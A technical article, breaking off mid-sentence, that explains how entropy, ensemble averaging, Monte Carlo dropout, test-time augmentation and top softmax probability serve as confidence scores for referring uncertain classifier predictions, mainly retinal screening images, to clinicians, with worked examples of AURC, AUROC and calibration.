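# Entropy and ensemble-based confidence for flagging unreliable classifier predictions

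## How a confidence score is used to flag predictions

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as a species for an animal photograph or "healthy" or "diseased" for a scan. Classifiers built on neural networks usually give a probability for every class. From those probabilities, the system can compute a confidence score, a single number that should be higher when the answer is more likely to be right. It can then withhold low-scoring answers and pass those cases to a person. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) traces this practice, called selective classification, to work by Chow in 1957. Researchers still disagree about which score to use. The main candidates are the highest probability that a single network gives, the entropy (a measure of spread) of probabilities averaged over several networks,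 and the amount by which several networks disagree. Much of the evidence comes from medical imaging, where a clinician receives the withheld cases.

### From a photograph to a score

Diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, is a leading cause of blindness among people of working age. Doctors can often prevent the loss of sight if the signs are caught in time, but screening is laborious. In *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection*, Leibig, Allken and colleagues (2017) trained neural networks to do the first reading of photographs of the back of the eye. They used 35,126 photographs for training and 53,576 for testing, all graded by clinicians from 0 (no retinopathy) to 4 (the most advanced form). Because the practical question is whether a patient needs to see a doctor, the researchers merged the five grades into two classes,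 healthy and diseased. The diseased class began at mild retinopathy in some experiments and at moderate in others.

Given one photograph, the last layer of such a network produces a raw number for each class, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ for $K$ classes into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Every $p_k$ is positive, and they sum to 1. If the logit for "diseased" is 2 and the logit for "healthy" is 0, the probability of disease is $e^2/(e^2+1)$, or 0.88. If the logit for "diseased" is 4 instead, the probability is 0.98. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) attribute many of networks' very high probabilities to this exponential, since a small increase in a logit can change the output a lot.

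The full set of class probabilities for one input is its predictive distribution. The simplest confidence score is the largest of these, the top probability, which many papers call the maximum softmax probability. With $K$ classes it is at least $1/K$, so with two classes it ranges from 0.5 to 1. A clinic that worries more about missed disease than about false alarms might classify a photograph as diseased at a probability of only 0.3, so the predicted class would not always be the one with the largest probability. Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022), in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, therefore define the score as the probability of the predicted class. With the usual cut-off of 0.5, this equals the top probability.

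Entropy uses the whole distribution. The formula comes from Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, who wanted a measure of how uncertain one is about an outcome when one knows only the probabilities:

$$H(p) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log p_k$$

A class with probability 0 contributes nothing to the sum. Entropy is 0 only when one class has probability 1, and it reaches its maximum, $\log K$, when all $K$ classes are equally likely. Any change that brings two probabilities closer together raises entropy. Logarithms in base 2 give entropy in bits, and those in base $e$ give it in nats, which Shannon called natural units. One bit is about 0.69 nats. Changing the base multiplies every entropy by the same constant, so it doesn't affect which cases look most uncertain, but a threshold set in bits is wrong for a score in nats.

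| Predictive distribution | Top probability | Entropy in bits | Entropy in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98, 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| 0.88, 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| 0.50, 0.50, 0, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| 0.60, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.60 | 1.77 | 1.23 |

With two classes, entropy depends only on the top probability and falls as that probability rises, so both scores rank cases in the same order. With more classes, the rankings can differ, as the last two rows show. The distribution with a top probability of 0.60 ranks as more confident by top probability, while the one concentrated on two classes ranks as more confident by entropy.

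### The rule and what it buys

To flag a prediction is to withhold it because its score fails to pass a threshold. For a score $s(x)$ that rises with confidence and a threshold $\tau$, the rule is:

$$\text{output}(x) = \begin{cases} \text{the predicted class} & \text{if } s(x) \geq \tau \\ \text{refer to a person} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Entropy is higher when a prediction is less certain, so one either flags cases with entropy above a threshold or negates the entropy and flags cases below a threshold. Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021), in *Second opinion needed*, compare this rule to a physician asking a colleague about an unusual case. They found that four of the most widely cited medical models published since 2016 had no way to abstain. When a model does abstain, the clinician can still see its output, along with a notice that it needs a second look.

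Coverage and risk describe the rule's effect on a set of cases. Coverage is the share of cases that the system does not flag, and risk is the error rate among those cases.

Suppose a network reads 1,000 retinal photographs and gets 100 of them wrong, an error rate of 10%. The system then refers the 200 photographs with the highest entropy to a clinician. If those 200 contain 60 of the errors, 40 errors remain unflagged among the other 800 photographs. Coverage is 0.8 and risk falls to 5%. Referring 200 photographs at random would remove only 20 errors on average and leave the risk at 10%, so the whole reduction comes from how the score ranks the photographs. However, the clinician must read 140 photographs that the network had read correctly.

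The retinal networks showed a smaller improvement. When Leibig and colleagues referred the most uncertain 20% of the test photographs, accuracy on the rest was at least 90%, compared with about 87% after random referral, so the error rate fell from roughly 13% to 10% or a little less. The difference is unlikely to be due to sampling, because the 95% confidence intervals for the two kinds of referral separated before 2% of cases had been referred. They measured uncertainty as the spread among 100 runs of one network with random units switched off, but entropy computed from the average of those runs worked about as well.

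Jaeger and colleagues describe two ways to choose the threshold $\tau$, both of which need labelled cases that were not used in training. For example, a hospital whose specialists have limited time can pick the threshold that refers 20% of those cases, while a hospital that cares most about avoiding mistakes can pick the one that leaves an error rate of at most 5% among the cases it does not refer.

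### Measuring a score without fixing a threshold

Comparing scores at one threshold can mislead, because a score that does well when the system refers 20% of cases may do badly when it refers 5%. Researchers therefore draw a risk-coverage curve. They sort the test cases from most to least confident and, going down the list, plot the error rate among the cases so far (the risk) against the share of all cases included (the coverage). The right-hand end of the curve is the classifier's error rate with nothing flagged. Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, drew this curve for a network that sorts small colour photographs into 100 classes. They used top probability as the score and tested on 10,000 images. The risk was about 0.29 at full coverage and about 0.06 at half coverage.

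The area under the risk-coverage curve, or AURC, condenses the curve into one number. With $N$ test cases, and $R_k$ for the error rate among the $k$ most confident,

$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} R_k$$

and lower is better. A list of five cases is enough to see how it works. Say the predictions, from most to least confident, are right, right, wrong, right, wrong. The error rates going down the list are 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5, and their mean is 0.197. Had the score put both errors at the bottom, the mean would have been 0.13. No ordering of these five cases does better than that, so even a perfect score has an AURC above zero whenever the classifier makes mistakes. For the 100-class network the floor was 0.048, and Geifman and colleagues subtract it to get an "excess" AURC that isolates the quality of the ordering.

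In 2018 they could find no agreement on how to judge confidence scores. By 2024 AURC was the leading measure for selective classifiers, according to *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2024). Its definition still varies slightly between papers. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) uses the sum above. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classifiers, uses the same sum but also averages over the possible orders of cases with tied scores. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) joins the points with straight lines and measures the area beneath. It also warns that pooling predictions from separately calibrated networks can give an AURC far from the mean of their individual values. AURC figures are safer to compare within a paper than across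 papers.

The other common measure is the failure AUROC. Pick one correct prediction and one wrong prediction at random. The failure AUROC is the chance that the correct one has the higher confidence score:

$$\text{failure AUROC} = P\left(s_{\text{correct}} > s_{\text{wrong}}\right)$$

with ties counting as half. A useless score gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. In the list of five there are three correct predictions and two wrong ones, which makes six pairs, and the correct prediction comes out ahead in five of them, so the failure AUROC is 0.83. Some papers treat the error as the thing to detect and others the success, but Hendrycks and Gimpel point out that the number is the same either way. The failure AUROC ignores how many mistakes the classifier makes and AURC does not, and researchers dispute which of them gives the fairer comparison.

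Calibration is a separate property. A classifier is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match what happens: of 100 predictions made with probability 0.8, about 80 should be right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that the large networks of the time failed this test, with average confidence well above accuracy, although a small network of an older design passed it. Their main yardstick was the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts $n$ predictions into $M$ bins by top probability and takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin $B_m$, weighted by the bin's size:

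$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

The expected calibration error (ECE) for the 1,000 photographs is simplest to compute with two bins, the 800 that the system kept and the 200 that it referred. Accuracy was 95% in the larger bin and 70% in the smaller. If the average top probabilities were 0.98 and 0.80, the ECE is 0.8 × 0.03 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.044. A badly calibrated network can still flag well, because flagging uses only the order of the scores. Calibration matters when someone wants to interpret a score of 0.95 as a 95% chance that the prediction is correct.

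### How predictions go wrong

A confidence score can flag a wrong prediction only if something about the case lowers the score, and whether this happens depends on why the prediction is wrong.

Some inputs are ambiguous. Retinopathy develops by degrees, and a photograph near the boundary between healthy and diseased may not contain enough information to classify it. Low confidence scores flag these cases. Leibig and colleagues found that grades 0 and 1 dominated the most uncertain photographs when they counted disease from the mild grade upward, and that grades 1 and 2 did when they counted from moderate. They also looked at patients with one healthy eye and one diseased eye, whose overall diagnosis is unclear. At one referral threshold, these patients supplied nearly 20% of the referred photographs but only about 8% of those the system kept. More training data will not necessarily resolve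 such ambiguity. Kompa and colleagues describe measurement noise as uncertainty that no amount of further data removes.

Other inputs are unlike anything in the training data. Kompa and colleagues give the example of a scan of a patient whose organs are mirrored left to right, shown to a model that has learned where organs usually lie. Jaeger and colleagues imagine a network trained to tell apes from bears that is shown either an ape of an unfamiliar breed, for which a right answer exists, or a meerkat, for which every available answer is wrong. Differences between the training data and the data in use are called dataset shift. Ideally the score would drop in these cases, but the softmax formula doesn't guarantee that. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a network that reads handwritten digits, its top probability averaged 91%. The score still helped distinguish digits from noise,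 because a randomly chosen digit scored higher than a randomly chosen noise image 90% of the time. The retinal networks were more uncertain on average about 49,101 everyday photographs containing no retinas than about real patients. But they were so often uncertain about real patients too that the score could not cleanly separate the two groups.

The hardest errors to flag are confident mistakes on ordinary inputs, where the photograph is clear and resembles the training data but the network gives the wrong class a high probability. Bernhardt and colleagues stress that most inputs a deployed system meets will be ordinary and that every model gets some of them wrong. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that the top probability of wrong predictions averaged 80% on a standard test with ten classes of photograph. In the example of 1,000 photographs, errors like these would be among the 40 that nobody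 flagged, and a stricter threshold would flag them only after referring a great many correct predictions. A few may be errors in the records rather than the network's. Leibig and colleagues suggest that an easy photograph recorded with the wrong grade should show up as a confident "mistake".

A single distribution of 0.5 and 0.5 can come from an ambiguous photograph or an unfamiliar one, and a distribution of 0.98 and 0.02 can accompany a right or wrong answer. Averaging the predictions of several networks before computing entropy can help because separately trained networks tend to make different mistakes, so the average is less confident in answers that one network alone would have got wrong with a high score. The top probability of one network needs no extra computation, and more elaborate scores have not consistently beaten it at finding errors. Measuring disagreement among networks as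 a separate score may distinguish an unfamiliar input, on which the networks differ, from an ambiguous one, on which they all give middling probabilities.

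## The case for averaging several networks

Training a neural network adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, until its answers fit the labelled examples. Many settings of the weights fit those examples about equally well, but ordinary training produces only one of them. Networks with different settings give similar probabilities for inputs close to the training data but can give very different ones for other inputs. Researchers who favour averaging therefore argue that a single network's probability leaves out a source of uncertainty, because another network that fits the data just as well might have given a different answer.

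Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, make the argument with a sketch of a two-class problem. A curve shows the logit that a network computes for each input. The training examples constrain the curve where they lie, but beyond them it reaches a large value, which softmax turns into a probability of 1 for an input unlike anything in the training data. Other curves that fit the examples give different logits for that input. Passing all of them through softmax gives a wide spread of probabilities, which shows how little the training data determine the answer. Gal and Ghahramani call this model uncertainty and object that people often mistake the softmax output of one network for a measure of it.

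Averaging the networks' predictions brings model uncertainty into the score. When networks that fit the data equally well agree about a photograph, the average is close to each network's prediction, but when they disagree, it falls between their predictions and usually has higher entropy.

### What averaging does to entropy

Suppose $M$ members each give a predictive distribution for the same input, where a member is either a separate network or one random sample of a network. The averaged distribution is the mean of their probabilities, taken class by class:

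$$\bar p_k = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_k^{(m)}$$

Here $p_k^{(m)}$ is the probability that member $m$ gives to class $k$. The predicted class is normally the one with the largest $\bar p_k$. The entropy of the average, which researchers call predictive entropy, serves as the score for flagging:

$$H(\bar p) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} \bar p_k \log \bar p_k$$

Take three networks that read the same retinal photograph and give disease probabilities of 0.99, 0.90 and 0.30.

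| | Probability of disease | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 0.99 | 0.081 |
| Network 2 | 0.90 | 0.469 |
| Network 3 | 0.30 | 0.881 |
| Mean of the three entropies | | 0.477 |
| Averaged distribution | 0.73 | 0.841 |

Suppose a clinic refers every photograph with an entropy above 0.5 bits to a clinician. It would accept the answer "diseased" from network 1 or network 2 alone, but the average gives the same answer with an entropy high enough to refer the photograph. If the patient is healthy, the referral catches a mistake that the clinic would have missed using either network alone. If the patient has the disease, the clinician has reviewed the photograph unnecessarily. So averaging improves flagging only if the members disagree more about photographs the system gets wrong than about those it gets right.

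When the networks' predictions differ, the averaged prediction is less certain than the individual predictions are on average, because entropy is a concave function. Each class contributes $-p \log p$ to the entropy. With natural logarithms, the second derivative of this term is $-1/p$, which is negative for every positive $p$, so its graph bends downward and a straight line between two points on the graph lies below the curve. The sum of these terms is concave too.

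Networks 1 and 3 show the effect. The midpoint of the line joining them has a height of 0.481 bits, the mean of their two entropies. The midpoint of their probabilities is 0.645, and the curve at 0.645 has a height of 0.938 bits. Jensen's inequality extends the result to any number of members and classes:

$$H(\bar p) \;\geq\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H\bigl(p^{(m)}\bigr)$$

The two sides are equal only when all members give the same distribution. For the three networks, the gap is 0.841 − 0.477 = 0.364 bits. Some researchers use this gap as a separate score for disagreement.

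The inequality concerns the members' mean entropy, so an individual member can be less certain than the averaged prediction, as network 3 is. It also requires averaging probabilities, not logits. Suppose one member has a logit difference of 0 between two classes, which gives a probability of 0.5, and another has a difference of 10, which gives 0.99995. Their mean entropy is 0.50 bits. Averaging the probabilities gives 0.75 and an entropy of 0.81 bits. Averaging the logits gives a difference of 5, a probability of 0.993 and an entropy of 0.06 bits, which removes almost all of the first member's uncertainty.

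Averaging affects top probability similarly. The largest probability in the averaged distribution can't exceed the mean of the members' largest probabilities, and in this example the two values are 0.73 and 0.86. With two classes, top probability and entropy also rank the averaged distributions identically. The benefit of averaging is therefore not by itself a reason to choose entropy over top probability.

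### Training separate networks

A deep ensemble is a group of networks with the same design, trained separately. Ensembles had long improved accuracy, but Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) described their paper, *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, as the first to test the uncertainty estimates of deep ensembles against those of the leading Bayesian methods.

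Their recipe first requires the loss, the quantity that training minimises, to be a proper scoring rule. This means that a network gets the best expected score only by giving the true probabilities. If 70% of the photographs that look a certain way show disease, the best answer for them is 0.7, and 0.99 scores worse on average. Most classifiers already meet this condition, since the standard loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class, is a proper scoring rule.

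The next step, adversarial training, is optional. It copies each training example, moves every input value in the copy by 1% of its range in whichever direction raises the loss, and trains on the copy with the same label. This smooths the probabilities around each example. Adversarial training improved results on handwritten digits for every ensemble size. On colour photographs of digits, it helped a single network slightly, and the benefit shrank as the number of networks grew.

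The engineers then repeat the whole training $M$ times, each time with new random starting weights and a new random order of examples, and average the resulting probabilities. The runs are independent, so they can happen at the same time. Every network trains on all the data. Older ensembles, especially those built from decision trees, often trained each member on a random sample drawn with replacement. A sample of $N$ draws from $N$ examples contains any given example with probability $1-(1-1/N)^N$, or about 0.63 for large $N$, so each member would miss over a third of the data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that sampling this way made the results worse. Training a neural network can reach many different solutions, and random starting weights combined with a random order of examples were enough to give good results.

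*Diversity Matters When Learning From Ensembles* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2021) attributes the method's success to this variety of endpoints. Many Bayesian approximations are more mathematically elaborate but cover fewer of the distinct solutions that fit the data.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommend five networks as a default, and their results on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, suggest why. One network misclassified 22.2% of the test photographs. Averaging two networks reduced the error to 20.5%, five to 19.1% and ten to 18.7%. Going from one network to five removed about 3 percentage points of error, while going from five to ten removed 0.4. The average loss followed the same pattern, falling from 0.959 with one network to 0.809 with five and 0.789 with ten. This loss penalises confident mistakes heavily, so the probabilities had improved along with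 the choice of category. But neither the error rate nor the loss measures how well the probabilities would flag the remaining errors.

### Sampling one network with dropout

Monte Carlo dropout builds an ensemble from a single network. Dropout began as a training technique that sets a random selection of the network's units to zero at each step, which discourages the network from fitting accidental details of the examples. Engineers normally turn dropout off after training and scale the weights to compensate, but Gal and Ghahramani leave it on. They run the same input through the network $T$ times, switching off a new random selection of units each time, and average the outputs.

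Their justification is Bayesian. A Bayesian treats the right weights, written $\omega$, as unknown and describes them with a probability distribution. Before training, this distribution is the prior. The training data $D$ turn it into the posterior, $p(\omega \mid D)$, which favours weights that explain the data. The prediction for a new input $x$ then averages over all possible weights in proportion to their posterior probability:

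$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, \omega)\, p(\omega \mid D)\, d\omega$$

Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a modern network. Gal and Ghahramani replace the posterior with a simpler distribution $q(\omega)$, which takes the trained weight matrices and sets random columns of them to zero. Zeroing a column has the same effect as switching off the unit that feeds it. They then show that training with dropout and a standard penalty on large weights also minimises a measure of the distance between $q$ and the posterior of a particular statistical model, the deep Gaussian process. Under this reading, each run with dropout is a draw from $q$, and the average over runs estimates the integral:

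$$p(y \mid x, D) \approx \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p(y \mid x, \omega_t), \qquad \omega_t \sim q(\omega)$$

Monte Carlo dropout was appealing in practice because it doesn't change training. Anyone with a network already trained with dropout can sample from it immediately.

Gal and Ghahramani demonstrated the method on a network that classifies handwritten digits. They gave it 12 versions of an image of the digit 1, each rotated further than the last, and ran each version 100 times. The network classified the first five as 1, the next two as 5 and the rest as 7. For the two images classified as 5, the probabilities varied widely between runs, even though a single run could give a very high probability. They suggest that a system should ask a person to label such an image, and they name entropy as one way to measure the uncertainty. The demonstration used only one rotated digit, so it doesn't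 measure how often the method catches real errors.

The number of runs needed depends on how precise the average must be. Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 to draw smooth graphs in another experiment but found that 10 gave a reasonable estimate. The variance of the averaged probability equals the variance among runs divided by the number of runs, $T$. If the probabilities for a photograph have a standard deviation of 0.27 across runs, the average of 10 runs has a standard error of 0.085 and the average of 100 has one of 0.027. Adding runs reduces this error but doesn't correct a poor choice of $q$.

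Lakshminarayanan and colleagues question whether $q$ is a good choice. They point out that a posterior has to depend on the training data, yet engineers often fix the dropout rate without consulting the data. They find it more plausible to think of dropout as an ensemble whose members share their weights, and this interpretation led them to try ensembles of separate networks. Gal and Ghahramani have some evidence against the objection about dropout rates. When they fitted networks to measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide, rates of 0.1 and 0.2 gave different uncertainty early in training but almost the same by the end. This evidence covers only two similar rates on one dataset of about 200 points. The theory also assumes dropout before every layer of weights, whereas the digit network had it before only one, as was usual for image networks at the time.

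Bayesian averaging assumes that one of the candidate models is correct and spreads weight across the candidates while there is too little data to identify it. Ensemble averaging does not make this assumption, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues expect it to do better when none of the candidates is correct. The arithmetic is the same in both cases for someone who only wants to flag errors.

### Varying the input

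Test-time augmentation keeps the network fixed and changes the input. Engineers often augment their training data with rotated, cropped or recoloured copies of the images. The test-time version makes such copies of the image to be classified, runs each through the network, and compares or averages the predictions. If a slight crop changes the prediction, the original prediction is less trustworthy.

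Ayhan and Berens introduced this as a way to estimate uncertainty for photographs of the retina. According to the systematic review *Uncertainty Estimation in Medical Image Classification*, they made 128 versions of each photograph by cropping, resizing and changing colours. They measured uncertainty by the interquartile range of the predictions, which is the width of the middle half. When they referred the uncertain photographs, the network was better at separating diseased from healthy eyes in the remaining ones. In a 2019 follow-up, *Expert-validated estimation of diagnostic uncertainty for deep neural networks*, Ayhan, Kühlewein and colleagues reported that experienced physicians also found the uncertain cases difficult to evaluate.

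Wang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Aleatoric uncertainty estimation with test-time augmentation for medical image segmentation*, supplied a mathematical account. They treat the image $X$ that a scanner records as one of many it could have recorded of the same anatomy:

$$X = \mathcal{T}_\beta(X_0) + e$$

$X_0$ is the underlying image in some standard position, $\mathcal{T}_\beta$ is a transformation such as a rotation by an angle $\beta$, and $e$ is noise. Nobody knows the actual angle or noise, so the method draws plausible values at random, subtracts the noise, reverses the transformation and runs the network on the result. For a slice through a fetal brain, which can lie at any angle, the method draws the rotation uniformly from all angles. Repeating this many times gives a sample of the answers the network would have given for other recordings of the same patient.

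Wang and colleagues compute entropy from the predicted labels and ignore the probabilities. Suppose the three predictions in the earlier example came from three versions of one photograph. Two votes would be "diseased" and one "healthy", which gives an entropy of 0.918 bits, compared with 0.841 for the averaged probabilities. The difference is much larger if all three versions give a disease probability of 0.51. The votes are then unanimous, so their entropy is 0, while the entropy of the averaged probabilities is almost 1 bit. Other researchers use the probabilities. *Quantifying deep neural network uncertainty for atrial fibrillation detection with limited labels*, a study of heart recordings, hides a random 10% of the signal in each version, averages the predicted probabilities and uses their standard deviation as the score.

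Wang and colleagues found that test-time augmentation gave better uncertainty estimates than dropout alone and reduced overconfident mistakes when outlining fetal brains and brain tumours in scans. This kind of task labels every pixel, and many of the uncertain pixels lie along the edge of an organ, where a small rotation can easily change the answer, so the result may not carry over to classifying whole images.

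The method has a weakness that separate networks don't share, because every version of the image passes through the same weights. If training has taught the network to mistake a harmless spot for a lesion, it may make the same mistake in all 128 versions. The alterations also have to leave the right answer unchanged. Blurring can erase a small lesion, and flipping a chest scan left to right produces the mirrored anatomy that Kompa and colleagues gave as an example of an unfamiliar input.

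### What each method costs

| Method | What varies between members | Training runs | Networks to store | Runs per case in early work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | Starting weights and order of examples | One per member | One per member | 5 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Units switched off | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| Test-time augmentation | Version of the input | 1 | 1 | 128 |

A deep ensemble of five networks takes five times as much computation to train as one network, and five times the storage. In use, though, it needs far fewer runs per case than the other two methods did in the early medical studies. Gal and Ghahramani note that the runs for dropout can be done in parallel, so the wait need not grow, although the total computation does. Even one after another, 100 runs took Leibig and colleagues less than 200 milliseconds per photograph on graphics cards of the time. That delay hardly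 matters for a screening clinic, but the extra computation adds up for a service that classifies millions of images a day.

Monte Carlo dropout requires a network trained with dropout. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues consider it an advantage of ensembles that they also work with networks that don't use dropout.

### Early tests on digits and letters

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues compared deep ensembles with Monte Carlo dropout on inputs that neither could classify correctly. They trained both on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and tested them on images of letters in the same format. A network that can answer only with a digit is wrong about every letter, so it ought to spread its probabilities over the ten digits. The networks were small, with three layers of 200 units, and used a dropout rate of 0.1, which had done better than 0.5.

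Both methods gave low entropy for digits, as they should. For letters, entropy rose much faster with the number of networks in the ensemble than with the number of dropout runs. Dropout still gave near-zero entropy for a sizeable group of letters, assigning them to a digit with almost complete confidence. The ensemble's networks agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1. Networks trained on photographs of digits and tested on photographs of objects showed the same difference between the methods. An ensemble trained only on ImageNet's dogs also became less certain about other subjects as it grew, but the researchers didn't run dropout on ImageNet because of the computation required.

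They then mixed digits and letters and simulated a system that accepts only confident answers. For each threshold between 0 and 1, they kept the images whose highest averaged probability reached the threshold and measured accuracy among them. With dropout, accuracy was low even at high thresholds because the model confidently classified many letters as digits. The deep ensemble was much more accurate.

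This was good evidence that separate networks produce fewer confident answers to nonsense than one network with dropout. It is weaker evidence about ordinary errors. Every letter counts as a mistake in the mixed test, so a method can get higher accuracy by being less confident about letters, even if it handles badly written digits no better. The curves also compare the methods at equal thresholds without fixing how many images each one keeps. An ensemble that generally gave lower top probabilities would withhold more images at a threshold of 0.9, and part of its higher accuracy could come from answering less often. A comparison at equal coverage would have removed that ambiguity.

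### The first large medical test

In their retinal study, Leibig and colleagues tested whether dropout's uncertainty identifies wrong diagnoses among real patients. They started from the weights of a network that had done well in a public competition on the same photographs and added dropout at a rate of 0.2 after each convolutional layer, which detects local patterns in an image. They trained one such network to detect mild or worse retinopathy and another to detect moderate or worse retinopathy.

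Their main score was the spread among the 100 dropout runs, not entropy. They used the mean disease probability $\hat\mu$ for the diagnosis and measured the spread by the standard deviation:

$$\hat\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(p_t - \hat\mu\bigr)^2}$$

The published formula puts the factor $1/(T-1)$ outside the root. This must be a misprint, because with 100 runs it would cap the score at about 0.05, and the reported values reach 0.27. One photograph with a mean of 0.36 and a standard deviation of 0.14 was correctly classified as healthy, while another with a mean of 0.68 and a standard deviation of 0.27 was wrongly classified as diseased.

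The standard deviation and the entropy of the mean can differ sharply. If all 100 runs give a probability of 0.5, the standard deviation is 0 but the entropy is at its maximum of 1 bit. The two scores worked about equally well on these photographs, so the study also supports predictive entropy, but only through a secondary comparison.

They measured the effect of referral by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen diseased photograph gets a higher disease probability than a randomly chosen healthy one. It has the same form as the failure AUROC but measures the quality of the diagnosis rather than the confidence score. They computed it for the competition photographs and for Messidor, a public collection of 1,200 photographs that were not used for training.

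| Test photographs | Lowest grade counted as disease | AUC, none referred | 10% referred | 20% referred | 30% referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1 | 0.889 | 0.898 | 0.908 | 0.918 |
| Competition | 2 | 0.927 | 0.938 | 0.947 | 0.956 |
| Messidor | 1 | 0.936 | 0.948 | 0.956 | 0.968 |
| Messidor | 2 | 0.955 | 0.965 | 0.973 | 0.978 |

The gains are steady in all four rows. England's diabetic eye screening programme required a test to detect at least 85% of diseased cases (sensitivity) and clear at least 80% of healthy ones (specificity). The networks met both requirements after referring between 0 and 20% of their decisions, depending on the network and the difficulty of the task. An older British recommendation was 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity. On Messidor, the networks met both standards with no referrals. On the harder competition photographs, they had to refer up to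 30% of decisions to meet one standard or the other. Sensitivity and specificity were measured only on the photographs that the system kept.

The strongest support for averaging came from a comparison within the same network. Leibig and colleagues turned dropout off, so that the network gave a single probability, and used the entropy of that probability to choose referrals. The improvement was smaller than with 100 averaged runs. For detecting mild disease, this method was worse than referring photographs at random until the share referred reached about 30%. They attributed this to poor calibration. Calibration usually doesn't affect a ranking, but two-class entropy always peaks at a probability of 0.5. If a network's probabilities run too high or too low, the photographs near 0.5 are not the ones whose diagnosis is most uncertain, and choosing by entropy refers the wrong ones to the clinician.

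Single-network entropy failed for only some of the networks in the same study. For the original competition network, a single probability was a working guide to uncertainty, with values near 0.5 marking the doubtful cases. The study had only one newly trained network per task, so it is hard to tell how much of the failure was specific to those networks. It also did not include a deep ensemble of separately trained networks. The researchers tried selecting the best 100 dropout versions from a much larger pool instead of taking 100 at random, but the gains were marginal and disappeared on the test data.

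### Making ensembles cheaper

Most later changes to these methods were meant to reduce the computation they require. In distillation, for example, engineers train a single network to reproduce the ensemble's probabilities, then discard the ensemble. Nam and colleagues found that this loses much of what made the ensemble useful. Large networks fit their training examples almost perfectly, so the ensemble's members give nearly the same predictions on them, and the single network has little disagreement to learn from. They therefore altered the training images slightly to make the members' predictions diverge and distilled from those images, which narrowed the gap between the single network and the full ensemble.

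Another response is to let the members share most of their weights. In BatchEnsemble, which Nam and colleagues use for their distilled networks, each layer has one shared weight matrix $W$, and member $j$ adds two short lists of numbers, $r_j$ and $s_j$:

$$W_j = W \circ \bigl(r_j s_j^{\top}\bigr)$$

The symbol $\circ$ means that corresponding entries are multiplied, so each member rescales the rows and columns of the shared matrix. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million shared weights and 2,000 extra numbers per member. Five members need 1.01 million numbers, compared with 5 million for five separate layers.

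Sharing can go further with a large pretrained network. Engineers can keep one copy of its backbone, the layers that turn an image into a list of features, and train several small output layers, called heads, on top of it. Suppose the backbone has 300 million weights and produces 1,000 features. A head for two classes then needs about 2,000 weights, so five heads add only 10,000, and each image passes through the backbone once. This takes far less memory and computation than five full networks, but it weakens the original argument for ensembles because all the heads receive the same features. If the backbone has lost the detail that distinguishes a lesion from a speck of dust, no head can recover it, and all five may give the same wrong answer. A similar concern applies to complete networks that start from the same pretrained weights, because only their new layers start with random weights.

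Recent medical systems also use test-time augmentation, which needs no second network. *A quantum-inspired cross-attention fusion network for multi-class eye disease classification* averages predictions over six views of each retinal photograph. On data from the same source as the training set, this raised accuracy by about 0.4 percentage points, a small gain for six runs per photograph. The paper used the method to improve accuracy, not to flag unreliable predictions.

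*A computationally frugal, open-source chest CT foundation model for thoracic disease detection* makes 50 versions of each chest scan with noise, blurring, contrast changes, flips, rotations and shifts. Its authors use entropy to compare models' robustness and say they did not aim for clinically calibrated estimates. They write that "the entropy of the 50 predictions was calculated and averaged", which seems to mean that they averaged 50 entropies instead of taking the entropy of the average prediction. Averaging the entropies of the three networks that read the retinal photograph would give 0.477 bits instead of 0.841, so a clinic with a threshold of 0.5 bits would not refer the patient.

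## The case for using one network's top probability

An ensemble is worth the extra computation only if it flags errors that a single network's score would miss. Defenders of the single network argue from decision theory that if a classifier's probabilities are correct and all mistakes are equally bad, no score is better than top probability for deciding which cases to refer.

### Chow's rule

Worn type and noise can cause errors when machines read printed characters. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, treated this as a problem in statistical decision theory. The machine can name a character or reject it, and its designer assigns a loss to each outcome beforehand.

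Suppose every wrong answer costs 1 and every referral costs $c$. Let $p_k(x)$ be the true probability that input $x$ belongs to class $k$. The policy with the lowest expected cost is then:

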